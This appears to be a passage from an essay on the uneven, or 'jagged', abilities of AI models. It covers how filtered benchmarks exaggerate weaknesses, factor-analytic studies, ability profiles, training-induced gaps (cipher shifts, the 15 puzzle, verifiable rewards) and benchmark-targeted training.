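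Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric", and their index, J, uses the human pattern of abilities as its standard. This is reasonable because people rely on that pattern when they decide what to trust. An employer who hires a mathematician doesn't check whether the mathematician can read a clock, but should check this with some models. However, a high J means only that a system differs from people, not that it is badly built or that people are more even in some absolute sense.

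Psychologists also worry that people and machines may not face the same test. In 2020 Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* that a failure may come from the limits a test imposes rather than a missing ability. He recommended giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each.

ARC-AGI-3 meets this standard in some respects. ARC Prize gave people and models the same written instructions and the same list of available actions, and told neither that they were taking an ARC test. Memory is harder to match, because in the standard set-up a model has only its own notes, whereas a person remembers the earlier moves. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with only its notes and 97.5% when it could keep its reasoning. If people had to forget the game after every move and continue from their own notes,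 many of those who finished would probably do much worse, but that wouldn't mean they had lost the ability to reason.

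## How much unevenness remains when selection is removed

A low score on a filtered test doesn't show how much of the apparent weakness comes from the filter. Working that out takes extra data, some of which test makers already have.

### Designs that separate selection from ability

The simplest way to measure how much unevenness remains without selection is to publish each model's results on the discarded items as well as the surviving ones, which together give its score on the full pool. If a model does 40 points worse in one subject than in another on the surviving items but only 5 points worse on the full pools, selection produced most of the gap. Having people answer a sample of the discarded items would show whether the filter also changed the human score. Phang and colleagues published scores on full and filtered sets. Humanity's Last Exam reported the total number of attempts but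 not how often each model succeeded.

Another design swaps the filter models. Researchers filter a pool once with model A and once with model B, then test both models on both versions. Let c be the number of points that a model loses because it filtered its own test, and assume that c is the same for both. Then

2c = (A on B's version − A on its own) + (B on A's version − B on its own)

The models' general abilities and the versions' general difficulties cancel out, so a large c suggests selection aimed at individual models. On SNLI filtered with AFLite, RoBERTa scored 71.4% on BERT's version and 62.6% on its own, while BERT scored 57.0% on RoBERTa's version and 61.8% on its own. This gives 2c = (71.4 − 62.6) + (57.0 − 61.8) = 4.0, so c is 2 points. The same calculation for the first two rounds of ANLI gives a c of about 26 points. That figure is rougher because the two rounds used different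 questions. Still, a larger c makes sense when workers can keep adjusting a question until the model fails. A small c doesn't rule out selection, because swapping versions can't detect failures that both models share.

Researchers can also draw fresh items from a sampling frame, a stated set of tasks with a rule for drawing from it. For letter counting, the frame could be every word in a particular dictionary and ten ways of asking the question, with a program picking one of each at random. The frame includes different wordings because, as Jo and Wilson explain, every test item combines a question with a phrasing, and most benchmarks give each question a single handmade phrasing. If selection caused the apparent weakness, the score on fresh items should rise toward the model's scores in other subjects. With 500 items per subject and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference between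 two subjects is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 2.5 points, so researchers could usually detect a gap of 7 points or more. A sampling frame can't correct for someone choosing the subject because models are bad at it.

Designers who have to filter can choose the items with one set of runs and score the model on another. If the score rises from zero on the first set to 40% on the second, many of the items were chosen because the model happened to fail them the first time. Rescoring corrects only for this luck. The chosen items still contain more of the model's lasting weaknesses than the original pool did, so the new score is too low for the subject as a whole.

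Reweighting tries to recover the pool score from the surviving items. Each item gets a weight of 1/q, where q is the probability that an item of its kind survived the filter. Suppose a pool has 800 easy items, which the model solves 95% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which it solves 20% of the time. Its average is 80%. A filter that requires one failure leaves about 40 easy items and 160 hard ones. On a rerun the model solves 38 of the easy items and 32 of the hard ones, or 35% overall. The easy items had a 5% chance of surviving and the hard ones 80%, so their weights are 20 and 1.25:

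(20 × 38 + 1.25 × 32) / (20 × 40 + 1.25 × 160) = 80%

If the weighted score is close to the model's scores in other subjects, selection explains the low raw score. But the estimate is sensitive to individual answers, since each of the 40 easy items is worth 2 points. If the model always solved the easy items, the filter would remove all of them, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

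### Splitting a gap into its parts

Suppose a model scores 90% on an arithmetic test and 30% on a reading test. The arithmetic test uses all 1,000 candidate items. The reading test uses only the 250 of its 1,000 candidate items that the model failed on a first run, and the 30% is the model's score when it was rerun on those 250. People have answered all 1,000 candidate items for each test.

| | Arithmetic | Reading | Gap in points |
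|---|---|---|---|
| Model, published tests | 90% | 30% | 60 |
| Model, full pools | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| People, full pools | 95% | 90% | 5 |

The gap shrinks from 60 points to 15 on the full pools, so selection accounts for 45 points. People also score 5 points lower in reading, which leaves 10 points of unevenness by human standards:

60 = 45 (selection) + 5 (harder for people too) + 10 (uneven by human standards)

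If the makers had published the run they used for filtering, the reading score would have been zero, and selection would have accounted for 75 of 90 points.

ANLI provides enough data for a rough version of this calculation, without the human part. RoBERTa scored 91% on the unfiltered MNLI test, and a near copy of the filter model scored 19% on ANLI's second round, a gap of 72 points. The filter model scored about 83% on all the questions workers wrote for that round. On this full pool the gap is only about 8 points, so selection produced nearly nine-tenths of the 72-point gap. The 8-point figure is approximate because the models differed slightly in training and nobody checked the questions that the model got right. It may also be too high, since the workers were trying to write questions that the model would fail.

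### What a general factor can show

Some researchers study the pattern of scores across many benchmarks instead of the score on any one. The method comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general ability, g, to explain this. Researchers use factor analysis and the related principal component analysis to look for a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences among test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores.

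Early studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three, corresponding to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026).

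Later studies mostly find one dominant factor. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported a first component that explained about half the variance and a second that barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models that score high on the second component are good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, hence the title. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) both found a larger first factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance and that up to three factors are larger than chance would produce.

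| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (of the variance that tests share) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The studies use different methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The share depends mainly on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation ρ, the first component would explain

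(1 + (K − 1) · ρ) / K

of the variance. Zhu's 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, which gives 81%, close to the 79% in the table. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

These results show that models tend to rank in a similar order on different benchmarks, which can happen even if every model is very uneven. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in mathematics, and 10%, 20% and 30% at reading clocks. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variance, yet every model is 50 points worse at clocks. If people average 50% in mathematics and 80% on clocks, with a standard deviation of 25 points on both, the jaggedness index J is 1.6 for all three models.

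Factor analysis works with differences from each benchmark's average across models. A weakness that all models share lowers that average without changing the differences, so the analysis misses it. It also misses the effect of a filter that lowers every model's score equally. A dominant factor therefore can't show whether models are uneven by human standards, or whether selection made them look uneven.

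Part of the dominant factor also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Early models do badly on almost everything and recent ones do well, so Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the dominant factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate of this drop is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. The adjustment also removes the effect of real improvements that developers made over time.

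The factor may be weakening. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

Factor studies provide some evidence that models' strengths differ in ways an overall ranking misses. Zhu predicted scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use from scores on other benchmarks. A single average predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors predicted 81%. This gain was small, and the single average did better than the three factors with a different family of prediction methods.

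Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the dominant factor. One ability may underlie performance on very different tasks, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. In the second case, models could be far behind on tasks that no developer has worked on, and standard benchmarks might not include those tasks. Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual, but outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which top models score poorly attract more attention, which would bias the evidence toward weaknesses.

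### Profiles based on what items demand

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) rate the demands of each item before estimating a model's abilities. They explain why with a comparison to high jumping, where a coach who knows that a jumper cleared 85% of her jumps still needs to know how high the bar was. Their work builds on ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025. In ADeLe, a language model uses expert-written scales to rate how much of each ability an item requires.

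Prunty and colleagues defined 18 abilities, with demand levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very high). GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated items from 22 existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed too much and merged the other 16 into eight groups, because the same items tended to require several of them. They then tested six Google and OpenAI systems on 19,535 items. For each ability k that an item requires, they calculated a margin

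m = c − D

where c is the system's ability and D is the item's demand level. They combined the margins in a way that gives the most influence to the smallest one, so that the weakest ability mostly determines whether the system succeeds. The probability of success rises with the combined margin along an S-shaped curve. Working backward from the successes and failures gives an estimate of each ability.

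| Ability | Average accuracy on items that require it | Average estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

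All six systems had similar profiles, and scores varied much more between abilities than between systems. Factor analysis can't detect this kind of shared unevenness. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had partly overcome one of the shared weaknesses, scoring 4.25 on action planning, while the next best system scored 2.37.

The systems look much more uneven in the ability estimates than in the raw accuracies. Semantic memory and instrumental reasoning differ by 4.4 points on the ability scale but only 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. The accuracies are close partly because they are calculated from mostly the same items, since 99% of the battery requires semantic memory and 92% requires instrumental reasoning. Much of the spread in the estimates depends on the assumption that the weakest ability decides the outcome. Prunty and colleagues chose the strength of that assumption by checking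 how well the method recovered the abilities of simulated systems. They had generated the simulated answers under the same assumption, so the check can't show that it holds for real systems.

The profile doesn't measure jaggedness either, because it lacks a human baseline. Prunty and colleagues had a rough idea of how many adults would meet each level, but they don't claim that the levels match fixed shares of the population, so level 3 in language and level 3 in object permanence may differ greatly in difficulty for a person.

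Demand ratings can correct for a test with too many hard items, but not for a filter that picked out a model's failures among items with the same ratings. Such a filter makes the estimate of the model's ability too low, because it keeps failures on items that the model would normally get right. Prunty and colleagues selected items by their demands, which doesn't add such a filter, but the original benchmarks may already have had one. About 6% of the battery comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that its makers chose because earlier models had scored below the average human rater.

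### Errors on items that people find easy

Items can also be sorted by how hard they are for people, which avoids using model failures. In *Nature* in 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, which they graded by how hard people would find them. Items that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too, which contradicts the popular version of Moravec's paradox.

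Zhou and colleagues found no range of easy items in which the larger, more heavily trained models either made no errors or made only errors that people could spot. These models also gave plausible wrong answers more often than earlier models, which tended to avoid the question. Since the grading didn't depend on which items models failed, a filter on model failures can't explain the errors. Whether the errors count as unevenness depends on how often people get the same items wrong. For example, if a model misses 5% of easy anagrams and people miss 3%, the model is unreliable but hardly uneven by human standards.

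Later evidence is less conclusive. The systems that Prunty and colleagues tested got fewer than half of the object permanence items right, although raters put 87% of those items at level 1 or 2 for that ability. The items may have been hard for other reasons, and no people took the test. In July 2026, Li and colleagues also found a high error rate on simple errands, but they chose that kind of scenario because models had failed the car-wash question.

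### How often people meet the weak spots

Even an unfiltered test can misrepresent the unevenness that users experience, because users don't do every task equally often. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are what an AI model knows, and the planks between them are its guesses, which sag more over longer spans. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres.

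In general, the average span that a user experiences is

average span × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the average. Here it is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the pylons stood at random points, CV would be 1, and the experienced average would be twice the simple one. In Gans's model the expected error is proportional to the length of the span, so a benchmark that gives every span equal weight understates the error by the same factor. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the error, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer spans. The model would be more reliable without becoming more even.

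This version always makes benchmarks too optimistic, because it assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. Real work is concentrated in certain places. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a more general condition. An AI system does worse in an organisation than on a benchmark exactly when the organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. If a benchmark gives n types of task equal weight, the difference is

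error at work − error on the benchmark = n × Cov(w, e)

where w is each task's share of the work, e is the system's error rate on it, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the more common tasks have higher error rates. Suppose two firms use the same system.

| Task | Error rate | Share of work, firm A | Share of work, firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 2% | 70% | 10% |
| Summarising reports | 4% | 10% | 10% |
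| Checking invoices | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Planning schedules | 24% | 10% | 70% |

The system's error rate is 10% on the benchmark, but 5.2% at firm A and 18.4% at firm B. A filtered benchmark with too many scheduling items would measure the system's general abilities poorly, but it could predict firm B's error rate better than the unfiltered benchmark.

Finding the right weights is difficult, even with records of how people use AI. Gans's model predicts that users learn to avoid the tasks on which AI fails, so the records would contain few of those tasks, even if people would like help with them. Users who avoid a task may also never discover that a newer AI model does it better.

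Surveys of work avoid this problem, but their results depend on the question asked. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees about their most important activities and the hours they spent on them. Checking ranked third in importance and took 10.2 hours a week, while computer use ranked fifth and took 15.7. Employees also said that planning, general knowledge and language mattered for nearly every activity. The tested systems were relatively weak at planning and strong at the other two, so these answers don't show whether benchmarks overstate or understate how well AI does office work. Gans recommends that AI providers publish results for each category of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights.

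## What training contributes to uneven ability

Full pools and fair samples can show how much unevenness remains after correcting for selection, but not what caused it. To find out whether training is the cause, researchers can predict which tasks a model's training should make hard for it, then test the model on them. If they collect failures first, they can usually think of an explanation afterwards. A prediction made in advance can turn out wrong, and if it turns out right, the result can't be due to someone picking items the model failed.

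### Failures predicted from next-word prediction

Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word in text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked what habits this training would leave in a model that people then use for other tasks. Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year, while the related scrub jay depends much less on stored seeds, so the nutcracker should have a better memory for places. Experiments confirm that it does. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents *Embers of Autoregression* as an example of analysing a system through the problem it solves, without looking at its inner workings.

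McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones that require the same steps. They also predicted that models would make more errors when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, and that unlikely text in the question would have a smaller effect. They did not predict that any of these tasks would be impossible for models.

Bayes' rule explains why the likelihood of the answer should matter:

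P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

Suppose a coded message has two possible decodings, where the right one is an odd sentence and the wrong one is an ordinary sentence that nearly fits. If the letters favour the odd sentence by 100 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common in text, the ordinary sentence comes out 10 times as likely. A perfect decoder would rule out the ordinary sentence however common it was. McCoy and colleagues claim only that an imperfect decoder trained on text should behave as if it did this calculation, not that models actually do it.

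Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". In a large collection of web text, the three most common shifts were 1, which people use to explain the idea, 3, which Julius Caesar used, and 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same 100 sentences from news articles, encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. They told it which shift they used and included a worked example.

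| Shift | Messages GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| any other | under 3% |

If accuracy were unrelated to frequency, the chance that the three most common shifts were also the three GPT-4 handled best would be one in 2,300. Small shifts require less counting, which might help with a shift of 1 but can't explain why 3 is so much easier than 2 or why 13 is easier than 4. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results either, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text, yet GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from that web text.

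They found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks.

| More common or default version | GPT-4 | Alternative | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort them in descending order | 80% |

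The last two rows show that GPT-4 had trouble with reverse alphabetical order but not with descending order. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions descending order slightly more often than ascending order. This comparison is evidence against the explanation that reverse order is simply harder for a model, whatever its training.

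GPT-4 also decoded likely messages more accurately than unlikely ones. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary news sentences, but only 13% when the researchers had replaced some words with unlikely ones and then shuffled the order. Its errors often read better than the right answer. In one example with a shift of 12, the message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

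McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected models to make mistakes, because researchers can't tell which items are harder for a model that never fails. The scores therefore exaggerate how often GPT-4 fails in general. But that choice affected both versions of each task, so it can't easily explain why one version was so much harder than the other. The researchers also report results that support their predictions weakly or not at all. For example, the likelihood of the question had no significant effect on GPT-3.5 in the cipher task.

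Whether these gaps count as jaggedness depends on how people would do on the same tasks. McCoy and colleagues reason that someone who can decode one shift probably knows the method and can decode any other. That argument is less convincing for sorting than for ciphers, because most people have practised alphabetical order far more than its reverse, so they too may make more mistakes when sorting in reverse.

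### A model trained to reason

OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested its preview version on some of the same tasks. The preview formed acronyms from second letters correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of every task.

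The gap might have closed, or the tasks might have become too easy to show it. Suppose the rare version of a task is two units harder than the common one on the S-shaped difficulty curve from earlier. A strong model might score 99.8% on the common version and 98.2% on the rare one, while a weaker model scores 73% and 27%. The difference in difficulty is the same for both models, but it lowers the strong model's score by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 46 for the weaker model.

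McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In the cipher task, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the hidden sentences were unlikely, but not when they were ordinary. The researchers made both versions of each task harder in the same way, and did not select items that o1 had failed.

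Accuracy also still depended on the answer, ranging from 47% on the least likely hidden sentences to 92% on the most likely. The length of o1's reasoning was another measure. The model used far more text to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although it was almost equally accurate on both. In three of the five pairs of tasks, however, its reasoning was almost the same length for both tasks.

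These results suggest that training for reasoning greatly reduced the unevenness but did not remove it. The preview of o1 is more than two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. If newer models decode every message correctly, researchers will again need harder versions of the test, or a measure such as reasoning length, to tell whether the effect has disappeared.

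### The 15 puzzle

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 trained on, so McCoy and colleagues had to use public web text to estimate how common each task was. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on data he made himself.

The 15 puzzle has 15 numbered tiles in a four-by-four grid with one empty square. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a string of symbols. The first 16 describe the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. He generated a million random boards, solved them with a conventional algorithm, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in these solutions.

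The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards (99.9%). It solved 2,996 of those with exactly the moves the algorithm would have made, and the other two by a different route. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so the errors did not come from choosing between two moves with similar probabilities.

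Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so there is a 72% chance that Bhatia's million random boards contained none. Accuracy was near perfect at the difficulty levels common in training but fell sharply on easier boards, which people learning the puzzle usually master first.

The weakness is narrower than it looks, because every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from the end. The model was trained on that situation a million times and almost always handled it correctly when it had made the earlier moves itself. But the training data almost certainly never included a nearly solved board written out as a starting position, which is a different string of symbols to the model even though a person would see the same board.

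The experiment also complicates the case for random sampling. Bhatia's test boards were drawn at random from all possible boards, each equally likely, but they did not reveal the weakness. If the model failed every board that needs 20 moves or fewer and solved all the others, it would still score above 99.9999% on random boards. On a test with equal numbers of boards at every length from 1 to 60 moves, it would score 67%. Both scores are correct, but the first predicts how the model will do on scrambled puzzles, while the second gives more weight to the puzzles a beginner would try.

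Bhatia's result is about the clearest evidence available that training alone can produce uneven ability, since Bhatia controlled all the data and didn't need a filter to find the failure. It is much weaker evidence about how uneven large commercial models are, because they train on a far wider range of text, in which easy examples of most tasks are common.

### Rewards that a program can check

Large models now go through a further stage of training that may create unevenness of its own. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), writes that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a major new stage in 2025. The model attempts a problem many times, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a coding task with automatic tests. A program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

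In its simplest form, this method cannot teach a model anything from a problem it never solves, because every attempt earns the same reward. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, which training can then reinforce.

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that the jagged frontier arises because models can practise some tasks more easily than others. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and have a program score them. Karpathy says that models improve quickly at such tasks, including mathematics and coding, and may surpass top experts. They lag behind in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that need both common sense and knowledge of the situation.

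The claim is plausible and fits recent results in mathematics well, but those results are not a controlled test. The main difficulty is that tasks a program can score are also the easiest to build benchmarks for. If models improved equally at proving theorems and at advising a company, the progress in mathematics would be much easier to see. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes the gains in checkable fields as both larger and "especially measurable". These are separate claims, and evidence that the gains are easier to measure can easily be mistaken for evidence that they are larger.

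Clock reading is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim, that models become good at tasks a program can check. A program can draw any number of clocks and check every answer, yet the best model in April's AI Index read clocks correctly only about half the time. Shift ciphers are just as easy to generate and check. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an edited interview, Karpathy (2026) adds a second condition that could explain such cases. He says AI companies build more training environments for skills that are worth more money, such as coding, and leave out many others that a program could check.

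The addition makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. A checkable skill may lag because no company trained for it, and an uncheckable one may improve because of training on something else. A fair test would start with two checkable skills at which a model is equally good, reward only one during training, and then measure both, along with skills that no program can score. It would also need a second copy of the model that got the same amount of training without the reward.

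The results for o1 are some evidence that reasoning skills transfer to tasks outside training. o1 did far better than GPT-4 on odd tasks that OpenAI seems unlikely to have prioritized, such as forming acronyms from the second letters of words. But OpenAI hasn't published o1's training tasks, and o1 may differ from GPT-4 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewards.

Haupt and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using a family of four-billion-parameter models that differed in only one kind of training at a time. For each benchmark item, they estimated how much each kind of training raised the probability of a right answer, then divided its price by that gain. Training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve for about half the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and further training on general text for only 14%.

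A developer who spends money on one kind of training will therefore improve some items much more than others. The exact shares are less certain because they depend on the prices. Haupt and colleagues put the cost of a reinforcement learning problem at 2.5 times that of an example answer, so a problem had to produce 2.5 times the gain to be equally cost-effective. They also left out 16% of the items, including those on which extra training seemed to make the model worse. Such items would be the most direct evidence that training can improve one skill while weakening another.

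Some of the contrast people notice comes from comparing different systems. Karpathy observes, according to The Decoder, that people who dismiss AI have often tried a free or outdated version, while those who are impressed use the best paid models for coding and research. In his example, OpenAI's free voice mode fails at silly questions while its top coding model spends an hour reorganising a large program. Two models of different strength can give an impression of unevenness even if each is perfectly even, but the jaggedness index applies to a single model.

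### From an uneven profile to training for benchmarks

Uneven scores also invite a conclusion about what developers are trying to do:

1. Models' abilities are uneven.
2. The peaks lie where performance is measured.
3. Therefore, developers selected for measured performance.

If the low scores come from filtered tests, the first premise is unsupported, because the underlying abilities may be even. In the earlier example of arithmetic and reading, the people who made the reading test caused most of the gap, so the gap is not evidence of the developer's aims.

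Filtered tests also weaken the second premise, because they show that researchers measure tasks AI does badly as well as tasks it does well. HellaSwag, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3 all began with low AI scores. To support the premise, researchers would have to compare AI performance on tasks that benchmarks cover with its performance on similar tasks that they don't, choosing the items in the same way for both.

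AI abilities could peak where benchmarks exist even if no developer ever looked at a benchmark, because the same factors may shape both training and benchmarks. Developers may train models to write code because customers pay for it, and researchers may build coding benchmarks for the same reason. Mathematics may be easy both to reward in training and to measure because its answers are easy to check.

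Haupt and colleagues have a mathematical model of what happens when developers do aim at benchmarks. A developer decides how much effort to spend on each kind of training, and extra effort becomes steadily more expensive. In the simplest case, where each kind of training improves only one task, the best choice for the developer improves task j by

xⱼ · vⱼ

where vⱼ is the task's weight in the benchmark and xⱼ is its improvability, which is high when training for it is cheap and effective. If mathematics has nine times the weight of clock reading and both are equally improvable, mathematics will improve nine times as much. If mathematics is also twice as improvable, it will improve 18 times as much.

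Transfer, where training for one task helps with others, changes this result. If the same training improves both tasks equally, the benchmark's weights don't make one improve more than the other. How much unevenness benchmarks create therefore depends on how strong transfer is. Studies of many benchmarks find a dominant factor in the scores, but this is compatible with either strong or weak transfer.

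### When the valleys become targets

A filtered test can draw developers' attention to the weakness it recorded. If a model scores 90% on an ordinary test, only a tenth of the items can still raise its score, whereas nearly all the items on a filtered test can. A developer who wants an impressive improvement therefore has a good reason to start with the filtered test, if its items are not too hard to improve on.

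The rapid rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3 is compatible with developers training for the tests, but doesn't show that they did, since scores on filtered tests tend to climb quickly anyway. Karpathy says that one famous failure, the question about the number of letters in "strawberry", has been "patched", and he offers the car-wash question as its replacement.

Training aimed at a filtered test can turn the test from understating a model's ability to overstating it. Suppose a model solves 7,500 of the 10,000 possible items in a subject. Designers publish a test of 250 of the 2,500 items it fails, so its launch score is zero, far below its true 75%. The developer then trains on material so close to the published items that the model learns 200 of them and nothing else. Its score rises to 80% on the test but only to 77% on the whole subject. If the designers drew a new test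 from the other 2,250 failures, the model would score zero again.

Someone who used the launch score would greatly exaggerate the weakness, and someone who used the later score might think it had almost disappeared. But if the training had taught a skill that all 2,500 items share, the score on the whole subject could have risen to 95%. The published score would be 80% in both cases, so it can't show which happened.

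### Fresh copies and close relatives

Researchers can tell these cases apart by writing new items to the same specifications and comparing scores. GSM1k, which Scale AI published in 2024, is a well-known early example. Its problems imitate those in GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but people wrote them from scratch, so no model could have seen them. Some models scored noticeably lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both.

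A model may also score lower on a copy of a test because the copy is harder, as happened with ImageNet-v2. A model that finished training before the original test came out can serve as a control, because its developer can't have tailored it to the test.

Suppose an older model scores 60% on the original test and 56% on the copy, while a newer model scores 90% and 80%. On the S-shaped curve, the extra difficulty that lowers the older model's score by 4 points should lower the newer model's by only about 2, because the newer model is closer to the top. The other 8 points suggest that the newer model's training favoured the original items. With 1,000 items in each test, the standard error of the newer model's drop is about 1.6 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

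Testing a model on a new version of a benchmark, with different questions of the same type, can reveal whether the developer trained on the published questions or near-duplicates of them. It can't reveal training on thousands of other questions of that type, because the model will do just as well on the new version. Such training may be fine if people want the model to be good at that type of question, but the score is misleading when readers take it as a sign of a broader ability, such as common sense or abstract reasoning.

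Detecting this requires tasks that need the same steps as the test but that nobody would think to train on. GPT-4 could decode most new messages with a shift of 1, so testing it on more of them would have revealed nothing unusual. Changing the shift to 2 lowered its score from 82% to 2%. Bhatia's model scored almost perfectly on a new version of its test with 3,000 boards, but failed on a board that needed a single move.
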